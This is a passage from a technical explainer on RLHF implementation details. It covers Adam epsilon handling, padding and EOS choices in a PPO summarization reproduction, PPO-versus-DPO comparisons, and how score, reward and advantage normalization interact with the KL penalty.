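$$\Delta_t^{\text{TensorFlow}} = \alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

To compare the two, replace $m_t$ with $(1-\beta_1^t)\,\hat{m}_t$ and $\sqrt{v_t}$ with $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}\,\sqrt{\hat{v}_t}$, then divide the top and bottom by $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$:

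$$\Delta_t^{\text{TensorFlow}} = \alpha\,\frac{\hat{m}_t}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_t}+\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}$$

The only difference is that TensorFlow divides $\varepsilon$ by $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$. With the usual $\beta_2$ of 0.999, this divisor is about 0.032 at the first step, so $\varepsilon$ is effectively about 32 times larger. The effect fades as training continues. The table below assumes that $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-5}$ and that a parameter's gradient stays at $10^{-5}$.

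| Step | Factor on ε in TensorFlow | PyTorch update, as a share of the learning rate | TensorFlow update, as a share of the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

PyTorch's first update to this parameter is about 16 times as large as TensorFlow's. The difference would hardly matter for a gradient of 0.01, which is a thousand times $\varepsilon$, because the first update would be 0.999 of the learning rate in PyTorch and 0.969 in TensorFlow. TensorFlow's version therefore works as an accidental warmup for parameters with small gradients. Choosing a larger $\varepsilon$ in PyTorch doesn't reproduce this behavior, because TensorFlow's effective $\varepsilon$ changes from step to step.

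To test whether this affects real training, Huang, Liu and von Werra recorded the prompts, answers and rewards from OpenAI's program and trained on them with each optimizer. They also wrote a TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch. Since the data were the same each time, this comes close to an ablation of the optimizer. They took these measurements after two epochs:

| Measurement | OpenAI's TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
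|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence from the initial policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With PyTorch's Adam, the policy had moved about six times as far and PPO clipped more than four times as many ratios. One token had become 1.8 times as likely, although the nominal limit is 1.2. This can happen because ratio clipping does not undo a large step that has already carried a token past the limit. The close match between the first and last columns is strong evidence that the treatment of $\varepsilon$ caused the difference. Huang, Liu and von Werra suspect that such jumps compound, since a policy that has moved further also incurs a larger KL penalty on its next batch.

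With the smallest GPT-2, the final model performed roughly the same under both optimizers despite the jumps. With GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, PyTorch's Adam produced much larger spikes in the KL divergence and the scores. In one run on the sentiment task, the divergence reached 17.5, although the program was adjusting β to keep it near 6. The researchers took this as a sign of over-optimization and concluded that the problem is worse for larger models.

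A TensorFlow-style Adam was needed to match OpenAI's 2019 curves, but the 2024 results show that PPO can succeed without it. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues used PyTorch's AdamW, a variant of Adam with a separate rule for shrinking parameters, again with $\varepsilon$ at $10^{-5}$. They did not include the TensorFlow difference among their 25 details, and they got their best results with their largest model, which has more than four times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL. The two projects also differed in task, models and KL control, so these results don't show why PyTorch's version didn't harm the larger model. One possible reason is a low learning rate, which shrinks every update in proportion.

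### The configuration that reproduced the summarization results

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues chose summarization because it is easier to judge than general chat. Readers can quickly spot the usual faults in a bad summary, which are errors, important omissions and made-up details. Short answers also reduce the compute needed for training. The team used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes of 1 billion (1B), 2.8 billion (2.8B) and 6.9 billion (6.9B) parameters, and trained each size with four random seeds on machines with eight H100 GPUs.

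OpenAI had searched for a good learning rate separately for SFT, the reward model and PPO. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues used 3 × 10⁻⁶ for all three stages and all three sizes, without any search. SFT was one pass over 116,722 human summaries in batches of 128. The reward model learned from one pass over 92,858 comparisons in batches of 64. For PPO they used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
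|---|---|
| Answers sampled in total | 1,000,000 |
| Answers per batch | 512 |
| Minibatches per batch | 1 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶, falling linearly |
| KL coefficient β | 0.05, fixed |
| Discount γ | 1 |
| GAE parameter λ | 0.95 |
| Clipping range for ratios and values | 0.2 |
| Weight of the value loss | 0.1 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 |

Training takes about 1,950 batches of 512 answers, with four updates per batch, for a total of about 7,800 updates. Each update uses the whole batch, so clipping can only take effect in the last three of the four passes. The value model starts as a copy of the reward model, as in PPO-max.

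Some of these details are informed guesses. According to OpenAI's paper, PPO training used a million answers in total, but the SFT dataset has only 116,722 posts to summarize. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues inferred that OpenAI reused the posts, so they went through the dataset about eight and a half times, reshuffling it after each pass. A successful run shows that this approach works, but OpenAI may have done something else.

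The researchers also formatted the prompts carefully. Each prompt contains the name of the Reddit forum, the title, the post and the cue "TL;DR:", in that order. If a prompt is longer than 512 tokens, the program removes the last paragraph of the post instead of cutting the text at a fixed point. This shortens one prompt from 519 tokens to 449. Simply cutting off the end would remove the cue, leaving the model with no sign that it should write a summary. The prompt has no space after the cue. The answer starts with that space instead, because tokenizers usually treat a space and the word after it as one token, and a space at the end of the prompt can lead to odd text. The researchers give these details as instructions and did not compare the alternatives.

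### Teaching the model to stop

Several of the most important details concern the end of an answer, starting with padding. A program can process several texts at once only if they have the same length, so it fills up the short ones with a padding token and ignores those positions when it computes the loss. Many models come without a padding token, and programmers commonly use the EOS token instead. The program then also ignores the real EOS token at the end of each summary, so SFT never trains the model to end a summary.

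Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues warn that a model trained with the same token for padding and EOS will often go on writing without stopping, which would add to RLHF's tendency to produce longer answers. They use a separate padding token, and their final models always end their summaries with an EOS token. They don't report a run with a shared token for comparison, but the mechanism is clear, and the paper's samples from pretrained models give some idea of the result. In one, a model that had never learned to stop at the end of a summary rambled and repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

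The reward model depends on the EOS token too. It produces a number at every position in an answer, but its training loss uses only the one at the EOS token, so the others have no defined meaning. In one summary that ends with "leave me alone?", the reward model gave −4.63 at "leave", −3.93 at "me", −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the EOS token. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that the numbers before the EOS token were almost always negative with every policy and reward model. A program that read the score from the wrong position would probably treat a good summary as a bad one.

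Using the EOS token as padding can make the program read an answer's score at the wrong position. To find the end of an answer, the program looks for the first padding token and goes back one position. If the EOS token doubles as padding, the first match is the EOS token that ends the answer, so the program reads the score at the token before it.

The two catalogues disagree about where OpenAI read the reward model's score in 2020. Huang, Liu and von Werra describe OpenAI's later code as reading it one position before the EOS token, while Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues read it at the EOS token and present this as OpenAI's method. Either position could work, but PPO needs to read the score where the reward model learned to produce it. OpenAI's 2019 code read the score at the last position of a fixed-length answer, without using an EOS token.

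An answer that reaches the length limit has no EOS token and therefore no valid score. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues give such answers a fixed score of −1. They suspect that OpenAI did the same in 2020, because its released model always finished within 48 tokens and its 2019 period rule worked in a similar way. The fixed score gives PPO a defined number for every answer and pushes the policy towards summaries short enough to finish. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues set the limit at 53 tokens, because reference summaries that take at most 48 tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer can take up to 53 with Pythia's.

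They did not train a policy without the fixed score of −1, and that score may not always be a penalty. After training the reward model, they shifted its scores so that the human reference summaries average 0, as OpenAI had done. Without such a shift, −1 could be a very good score or a very bad one. But unlike the 2019 procedure, the shift does not change the spread of the scores. On validation data the standard deviation was between 1.4 and 1.9, depending on the size of the reward model, so −1 is only about half to three-quarters of a standard deviation below the average reference.

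Ordinary summaries can score lower than −1, the fixed score for unfinished answers. In two of the paper's samples, summaries by the 1B SFT model scored −3.4 and −4.0 under the 6.9B reward model. Two samples are too few to show how common this is, and the 1B policy was trained against a 1B reward model, which may have scored them differently. Still, they suggest that the fixed score could encourage unfinished answers at the start of training. It didn't in practice, probably because the SFT model had already learned to stop and PPO soon raised the scores of finished summaries. The 1B PPO model's summaries of the same two posts scored 2.9 and 1.3, so by then a score of −1 would penalize an unfinished answer. A developer with a different reward model should check where −1 falls among the SFT model's scores before copying it.

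### Padding on the correct side

A language model adds each new token after the last position of its input, so padding a short prompt on the right puts filler between the prompt and the answer. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore pad prompts on the left for PPO, as Hugging Face's software requires for this kind of model. They pad on the right when training the reward model, so it can receive the same text in two layouts. They found that this changed the 6.9B reward model's average score by only 0.0005.

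Padding can do more damage if the program numbers the positions incorrectly. GPT-2 learned a separate meaning for each position number, so it processes a prompt that begins at position 7, after seven padding tokens, differently from the same prompt at position 0. Huang, Liu and von Werra counted only real tokens and got the same outputs as OpenAI's code, apart from rounding. When they also supplied their own position numbers during generation, the policy's output collapsed because Hugging Face's software had already corrected the numbering.

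The same software stops generating at an EOS token by default, but the 2019 code always sampled the full 24 tokens, so the reproduction had to turn early stopping off. With an EOS rule like the one for TL;DR, this choice doesn't change the finished answer, because later tokens cannot influence earlier ones and the program discards everything after the EOS token.

### How close did the summaries come?

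OpenAI had reported in 2020 that larger models gave better results, and Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues found the same at every stage. Larger SFT models wrote summaries that overlapped more with human-written ones. The reward models' accuracy on validation comparisons rose from 63% at 1B parameters to 67% at 2.8B and 69% at 6.9B. The validation comparisons were harder than the training ones because they covered 241 pairings of summary sources instead of 47.

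The researchers judged the final policies by asking GPT-3.5 to choose between each model's summary and the human reference, presented in random order. GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9B model's summaries nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3B model. This comparison is a useful check on the whole pipeline, although both models are at least twice the size of OpenAI's.

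Beating the references nearly 80% of the time is less impressive than it sounds, because the references are summaries that Reddit users added to their own posts, and some are little more than notes. One reads "long relationship; fell in love with an other person; admitted it", followed by a wish that the feelings would go away. The 6.9B reward model scored it −1.7, well below its score for the PPO summary of the same post.

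PPO summaries were generally longer than SFT summaries, and GPT-3.5 preferred PPO's summaries more often as they got longer. GPT-3.5 may be biased toward long summaries, or long summaries may cover more of the post. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore grouped the summaries by their length relative to the reference and compared PPO with SFT within each group. GPT-3.5 preferred PPO's summaries at every length. This is much better evidence than the overall percentage that the policy learned something besides writing more, but it still relies on a single AI judge. The only PPO setting they switched on and off was reward whitening. It made the summaries shorter, and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often, but it made little difference at equal length.

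GPT-3.5, which served as the judge, agreed with the 6.9B reward models on about 77% of summary pairs, with the 2.8B models on 73%, and with the 1B models on only about 40%, which is worse than chance. A 1B policy could therefore earn a higher score from its reward model while GPT-3.5 judged its summaries to be worse, even with no error in the PPO code. Two of the 1B runs over-optimized badly with the same settings that worked at the larger sizes.

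## What settings did PPO need to beat direct preference optimization?

While some groups were repairing PPO, many open projects switched to direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, presented it as a way to learn from human comparisons without reinforcement learning. DPO trains the policy on pairs of existing answers, so it samples no new ones and needs no separate reward model or value model. It minimizes this loss:

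$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

$h_\theta$ is the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, and the expression is the reward model's loss with $\beta h_\theta$ in place of each score. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has doubled the preferred answer's probability relative to the reference model and halved the other's. The input to $\sigma$ is then 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that a person prefers the preferred answer to the other, and training increases this probability.

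The replacement follows from the objective that PPO maximizes. The policy with the highest average score after the KL penalty satisfies

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{S(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the score gives $\beta \log (\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the loss subtracts one score from the other. In theory, then, the two methods aim at the same policy. In practice they learn from different text, because PPO trains on the policy's own latest answers while DPO trains on a fixed set that other models may have written.

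Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO beat PPO at controlling sentiment and matched or beat it on summarization and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The result of such a comparison depends on how well the researchers configured PPO, because many small details can ruin a PPO run. DPO has only a few settings, mainly $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

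Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) provided an early tuned baseline in *AlpacaFarm*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and measured how often judges preferred its answers to those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. With language models in place of human annotators, PPO and DPO tied at 46.8%. With human labels and human judges, PPO reached 55.1%, compared with 44.3% for the SFT model, but they reported no human evaluation of DPO. PPO performance usually peaked after 40 to 80 of the 390 planned batches, so evaluating only the final checkpoint would have underrated it.

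### Three changes to a basic PPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked why DPO did so well on academic benchmarks when ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO. They started from a basic PPO with 64 answers per batch. They first normalized the advantages, then raised the batch size to 512, and finally replaced the frozen reference model with a moving average of the policy.

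They tested these changes on chat and programming tasks. For chat, they trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and rated its answers with a separate reward model from the OpenAssistant project, which they had not used in training. For programming, they trained CodeLlama-34B on two sets of competition problems, APPS and CodeContest, without a learned reward model. On APPS, a program received a reward of 10 if it passed all the test cases and 0 otherwise.

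Each row in the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. The APPS columns give the share of problems at each of three difficulty levels that the model solved with at least one of five programs. The CodeContest columns give the same measure for 10, 100 and 1,000 programs.

| Configuration | HH-RLHF rating | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContest, 10 | CodeContest, 100 | CodeContest, 1,000 |
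|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 0.9% | 4.3% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 4.3% | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| + normalized advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 6.8% | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| + batch of 512 | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 5.1% | 12.8% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 6.8% | 13.7% | 21.4% |

On chat, basic PPO produced almost all of the improvement, raising the rating by 0.174. The three changes together added 0.012. Normalizing the advantages added 0.010, the moving reference added 0.002, and the larger batch added nothing.

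The changes mattered far more for programming. Basic PPO cut the SFT model's success rate on introductory APPS problems by more than half, and normalizing the advantages brought it back to about where it started. PPO clearly overtook the SFT model on these problems only with the larger batch. Xu and colleagues write that the larger batch brought the most significant benefit, which fits some of the results if one counts only gains beyond the SFT model. When each setting is compared with the one before it, normalization gave the larger gain on every programming measure except CodeContest with 100 programs, where each change added 3.4 points.

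The difference between the tasks is probably due to how often the reward is informative. If 2% of programs pass their tests, a batch of 64 contains about one success and a batch of 512 about ten, so the smaller batch gives a very noisy estimate of what to reinforce. In chat, the reward model scores every answer, so a batch of 64 may be enough.

The ablation table doesn't show what a large batch or a moving reference would do without normalized advantages, because the researchers added the changes in one fixed order. It also gives only one figure for each configuration, so it doesn't show how much repeated runs would vary. With 10 attempts on CodeContest, the larger batch lowered the success rate from 6.8% to 5.1% and the moving reference restored it, which looks more like noise than a real effect.

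The full recipe also didn't help every model. On APPS, CodeLlama-7B solved 30.0% of the introductory problems after SFT and 29.4% after PPO, and its scores also fell slightly at the other two levels.

### What a moving reference restrains

A moving reference follows the policy at a distance. At regular intervals, the program sets

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

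where $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ stands for the reference model's parameters and $\alpha$ is a number slightly below 1. Xu and colleagues don't give the value of $\alpha$ they used, so nobody can copy this part of the recipe exactly from the paper.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.99, the program moves the reference after every update, and each update raises the log-probability of some token by 0.001. With a frozen reference, the gap between the two models is 1.0 after 1,000 updates and 2.0 after 2,000. With a moving reference, the gap settles at about 0.1 and stays there, because the reference is always about 100 updates behind. (This treats the log-probability as if it changed in proportion to the parameters, which is only roughly true.)

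With a frozen reference, the KL penalty limits how far the policy ends up from the SFT model. If the reference moves, the penalty instead limits how fast the policy changes, so a policy that drifts slowly can end up far from the SFT model while incurring little penalty.

Xu and colleagues wanted the reference model to move during training because a frozen one can hold the policy too close to the SFT model on hard tasks. That makes sense for programming, where test cases check each program and the policy has less to exploit. It is riskier for chat, where a frozen reference keeps the policy near text that the reward model can judge. With a moving reference, the KL divergence, which Zheng and colleagues had used as a warning sign, also no longer shows how far the policy has drifted from the SFT model. A developer could keep a frozen copy of the SFT model to measure that drift.

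The chat result gives little reason to accept that risk. With the moving reference, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the HH-RLHF rating from 0.718 to 0.720, the same gain as adding the moving reference had produced.

### How strong was the DPO opponent?

With all three changes, PPO scored 0.718 on HH-RLHF and DPO scored 0.611. GPT-4 compared their answers to 100 prompts and preferred PPO's on 42 and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in five. Human judges also preferred PPO's answers more often, 45% to 29%, but they agreed with GPT-4 only 60% of the time.

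Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect DPO to do worse than PPO. In their example, the reference model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only comparison in the data prefers the first answer to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer's probability is 0, even if the policy gives the third answer 90% and the first only 10%. PPO's objective rules out that policy, because the KL penalty is infinite when a policy gives any probability to an answer that has none under the reference model. Real language models give every answer some probability, so this extreme case doesn't arise, but it illustrates that DPO puts little constraint on answers missing from its data, whereas PPO samples such answers and can penalize them.

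Experiments on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, suggest that DPO, like PPO, can lose because of poor preparation. Starting from a Llama 2 7B model trained on general instructions, DPO gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time, compared with 99.5% for PPO. Fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe answers raised DPO to 71.8%. Removing pairs whose answers were both safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%, but made the answers less helpful.

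The researchers also ran iterative DPO, in which the latest model generates new answers, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. It scored 0.678 on HH-RLHF, closing about three-fifths of the gap between DPO and PPO. Much of PPO's lead on this task may therefore come from training on fresh answers using a reward model, which iterative DPO also does.

The comparison may also depend on DPO's settings. Xu and colleagues tried several batch sizes and values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* tested 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and got its best results with 0.01, which is below that range. On CodeContest, Xu and colleagues' DPO model wrote meaningless fragments and solved no problems, although the SFT model had solved 15.2%. This failure may be due as much to the DPO configuration as to the method.

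### A closer contest on five datasets

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington gave both methods the same labeled data and the same starting model, TÜLU 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on instructions. They used 60,908 comparisons from each of four datasets and 20,465 from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots. They averaged the results over six categories of benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 56.8.

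| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points. The researchers found this difference statistically significant, but it is small. When they reran the UltraFeedback configuration as the baseline for a batch-size test, it averaged 61.7 instead of 62.2. If two runs of nominally the same setup can differ by half a point, the results on HH-RLHF and Nectar are too close to show which method is better.

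PPO and DPO differed more in some categories than they did on average. PPO was better at coding on every dataset, by 2.9 points on average, and better at reasoning by 1.3 points, but it was 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead in safety comes almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where the safety score dropped from 91.8 for the SFT model to 79.4 with PPO and 67.3 with DPO. On the other four datasets, DPO was slightly safer on average.

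The PPO configuration has little in common with the one from Xu and colleagues:

| Setting | Dubois and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | *Unpacking DPO and PPO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per batch | 512 | 512 | 64 |
| Minibatches per batch | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Passes through the prompts | Up to 10 | 5 for chat, 16 for code | 1 |
| Policy learning rate | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| GAE parameter λ | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
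| KL coefficient β | 0.02 with human labels, 0.002 with simulated ones | 0.1 | 0.05, or 0.0325 with a larger reward model |
| Advantages | Normalized | Normalized | Normalized |
| Reference model | Frozen | Moving average | Frozen |

The Allen Institute group made one update on each batch of 64 answers, so ratio clipping, as usually defined, never took effect. Making several passes over each batch destabilized their training, although Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues made four passes without trouble on summarization. Going through the prompts more than once did not improve results and occasionally made a run collapse.

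Answers could be up to 1,024 tokens long. If an answer reached the limit without finishing, the program replaced its score with a large negative number such as −10, which the researchers call the EOS trick. The summarization recipe similarly used a fixed −1, but −10 is much less likely to fall among the scores of ordinary finished answers. The researchers list the trick among the details of a stable implementation but did not test PPO without it. Dubois and colleagues did not use it, and their PPO still improved on SFT.

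### Why the batch-size results differ

A batch size of 512 improved Xu and colleagues' results on programming, but when the Allen Institute group raised theirs from 64 to 512, their average score fell slightly, from 61.7 to 61.1. Their training time also fell, from 60 hours to 12, because the program could generate many answers at once.

The two experiments changed different things. The Allen Institute group still used 64 answers for each update, so a batch of 512 meant eight updates in a row, with the later ones using answers from an increasingly outdated policy. At first this severely destabilized training. The value model was learning too slowly to provide reliable advantages, and the researchers had to recompute its predictions and the log-probabilities before each update. Xu and colleagues' configuration splits a batch of 512 into four, which gives 128 answers per update, twice as many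 as their entire small batch.

Using more answers per update reduces noise, but making more updates per batch leaves the answers stale. The Allen Institute group saw some sign of this trade-off when they used batches of 256 prompts, with four answers to each prompt and four times as many answers per update. The average score recovered to 61.4, and training took 32 hours. The largest of these score differences, 0.6 points, is barely more than the half-point gap between their two baseline runs, so the evidence for faster training is much stronger than the evidence for lower quality.

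### How much came from the algorithm?

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* varied four things, including the choice of algorithm. The table gives average benchmark scores before and after each change.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data: the worst of 14 datasets to the best, with DPO | 51.5 | 61.0 |
| Algorithm: DPO to PPO, on the best dataset | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Reward model: 13 billion to 70 billion parameters | 62.2 | 62.8 |
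| Prompts: more mathematics and code, with the larger reward model | 62.8 | 62.4 |

The first row shows the gap between the best and worst of 14 datasets, which is about eight times the gain from switching to PPO. A developer who already had Nectar, a good synthetic dataset, would have gained only 1.8 points by switching to UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rates each answer separately on several qualities. That is still more than the 1.2 points from switching to PPO.

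Better reward models helped less than their test scores suggested. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on a wider mix of data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it averaged 61.6, slightly worse than before. The 70-billion-parameter reward model helped, mainly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. That run also used a lower $\beta$, so the larger reward model may not account for all of the improvement.

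The choice of prompts mattered when the goal was narrow. PPO reached 62% accuracy on GSM8K, up from 46% for the SFT model, when it used prompts from the GSM8K training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model. DPO can't use unlabeled prompts in this way.

The group repeated part of the comparison on Llama 3 8B. They write that DPO did better than PPO there, but this looks like a mistake, since DPO scored 64.1 in their results and PPO scored 64.9 or 65.8, depending on the reward model. But with the mixed prompts, PPO fell to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3. The same settings had worked with those prompts on Llama 2, so a configuration that beats DPO on one model can fail on another.

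PPO's gains were also expensive. Training on UltraFeedback took three days, plus about ten hours for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours.

### Does beating DPO show that a setting matters?

PPO did not need Xu and colleagues' three changes to beat DPO on chat. On HH-RLHF, their basic PPO scored 0.706 without any of them, far above DPO's 0.611. The Allen Institute group also beat DPO with a small batch and a frozen reference model. A win over DPO reflects the whole setup, including the reward model, the fresh answers PPO trains on and the effort spent tuning each method.

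Normalized advantages or larger batches might make runs fail less often, a benefit that final scores from successful runs would not show. Basic PPO's very poor results on APPS make this more plausible, but testing it for chat would require repeated runs with and without each setting.

Whether PPO beats DPO can also depend on the benchmark. When the Allen Institute group continued training their best PPO model for three passes through the prompts, its score kept rising on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey precise instructions, peaked halfway through the first pass. PPO led DPO by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, much more than on the full set of benchmarks, so a study that relied on a language model as its judge would have found a clearer win for PPO.

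Two later papers offer indirect evidence on the ranking. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes from a review of earlier work that DPO is more sensitive than PPO to data quality and to a mismatch between the data and the starting model. The review cites the Allen Institute study among others, so this is not independent confirmation. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proposes a new method, CPO, and reports a win rate of 25.15% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 24.60% for DPO. DPO has kept changing too, so a PPO recipe that beat the 2023 version has not necessarily beaten its successors.

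## Should scores and advantages be normalized or clipped?

All three tuned versions of PPO in the DPO comparisons normalized the advantages. PPO-max normalizes the scores instead, and OpenAI's 2019 code whitens the rewards, which combine the score with the KL penalty. All three steps divide by a standard deviation, but at different points in the calculation, and only score normalization changes how strongly the KL penalty restrains the policy.

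### Four operations with similar names

Score normalization, as in PPO-max, replaces the score $S$ with $(S - \mu)/s$ before the program subtracts the KL penalty, where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of a set of scores. Reward whitening happens later, when every token already has its reward $r_t$:

$$\tilde{r}_t = \frac{r_t - m}{d} + m$$

Here $m$ and $d$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the token rewards in a batch. Adding $m$ back at the end keeps the average reward the same. Advantage whitening comes last, after GAE, and usually leaves the mean at zero:

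$$\tilde{A}_t = \frac{\hat{A}_t - \bar{A}}{d_A}$$

where $\bar{A}$ and $d_A$ are the mean and standard deviation of the advantages. The fourth operation is clipping, which forces a number into the range from $-\delta$ to $\delta$. A program can clip scores, rewards or advantages, with or without rescaling them first.

The table shows these operations applied to the three-token answer from the earlier worked example, which had a raw score of 2.0. We assume that past scores have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5 and, unrealistically, that the batch contains only this answer.

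| Quantity | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | −0.025 | −0.010 | 2.005 |
| Rewards after normalizing the score | −0.025 | −0.010 | 0.805 |
| Rewards after clipping the raw score at 1.5 | −0.025 | −0.010 | 1.505 |
| Rewards after whitening, mean kept | −0.058 | −0.043 | 2.071 |
| Original advantages | 0.906 | 0.770 | 0.505 |
| Advantages after whitening | 1.076 | 0.257 | −1.333 |

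Normalizing or clipping the score changes only the last reward. Reward whitening changes all three rewards but keeps their sum at 1.970. Advantage whitening gives the last token a negative advantage, so PPO would make that token less likely even though the answer did better than predicted. In a real batch, the mean covers tokens from many answers, so a token gets a negative advantage only if its advantage before whitening was below the batch average.

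Sources use these terms differently. Zheng and colleagues use "score" for both the reward model's output and the advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses "normalization" for rescaling scores to between 0 and 1 and "whitening" for giving rewards or advantages a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. By that definition, PPO-max whitens its scores. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023), a paper on using PPO's value model to generate better text, uses clearer terms. In that paper, reward normalization rescales the score of a whole answer, and reward whitening rescales the token rewards within a batch.

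### Normalizing the score changes the KL penalty

Suppose a program divides the score by $s$ but leaves the KL penalty as it was. If $K$ is the sum of the log-probability differences over an answer, the total reward becomes

$$\frac{S}{s} - \beta K = \frac{1}{s}\left(S - \beta s K\right)$$

The factor $1/s$ in front scales all rewards equally, so it doesn't change which answers are best. Inside the brackets, the score is unscaled and the KL coefficient is $\beta s$. Dividing the score by its standard deviation therefore acts like multiplying β by that standard deviation. The blog post *ppo norm* (2023) uses the same relationship to argue that score normalization is unnecessary, because adjusting β has the same effect.

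The effect is easy to calculate for the reward models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues shifted the scores but did not rescale them, and they used a β of 0.05. Had they also divided by the standard deviation on their validation data, PPO would have behaved as if β were higher:

| Reward model | Standard deviation of scores | Effective β after normalizing |
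|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.66 | 0.083 |
| 2.8B | 1.36 | 0.068 |
| 6.9B | 1.91 | 0.096 |

The penalty would have been nearly twice as strong for the largest model, and the three sizes would no longer have shared the same effective β. Zheng and colleagues also used a coefficient of 0.05 when they tested the KL penalty, but PPO-max normalizes its scores, so the strength of the penalty may differ between the two recipes. To compare the strengths, a developer would need the standard deviation of the Fudan reward model's raw scores.

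Subtracting the mean matters less, because it lowers the score of every finished answer by the same amount, and the value model can learn to predict this. The exception is when unfinished answers get a fixed score. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, a fixed score of −1 becomes −3 if the program inserts it before normalization, but stays at −1 if the program inserts it afterwards.

The effect of normalization also depends on when the program measures the mean and standard deviation. According to Huang, Liu and von Werra, OpenAI's 2019 code stored the correction as two constants, a gain of $1/s$ and a bias of $-\mu/s$. These stayed the same throughout PPO, so normalization did not change the penalty's relative strength during a run, although the program could still adjust β itself. PPO-max instead updates the mean and standard deviation during training. If the policy's scores become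 more alike and the recorded standard deviation falls from 1.6 to 0.8, the effective β halves, perhaps just when the policy has moved furthest from the reference model. A burst of extreme scores would raise $s$ and strengthen the penalty. A developer who uses running statistics should therefore log $s$ alongside β.

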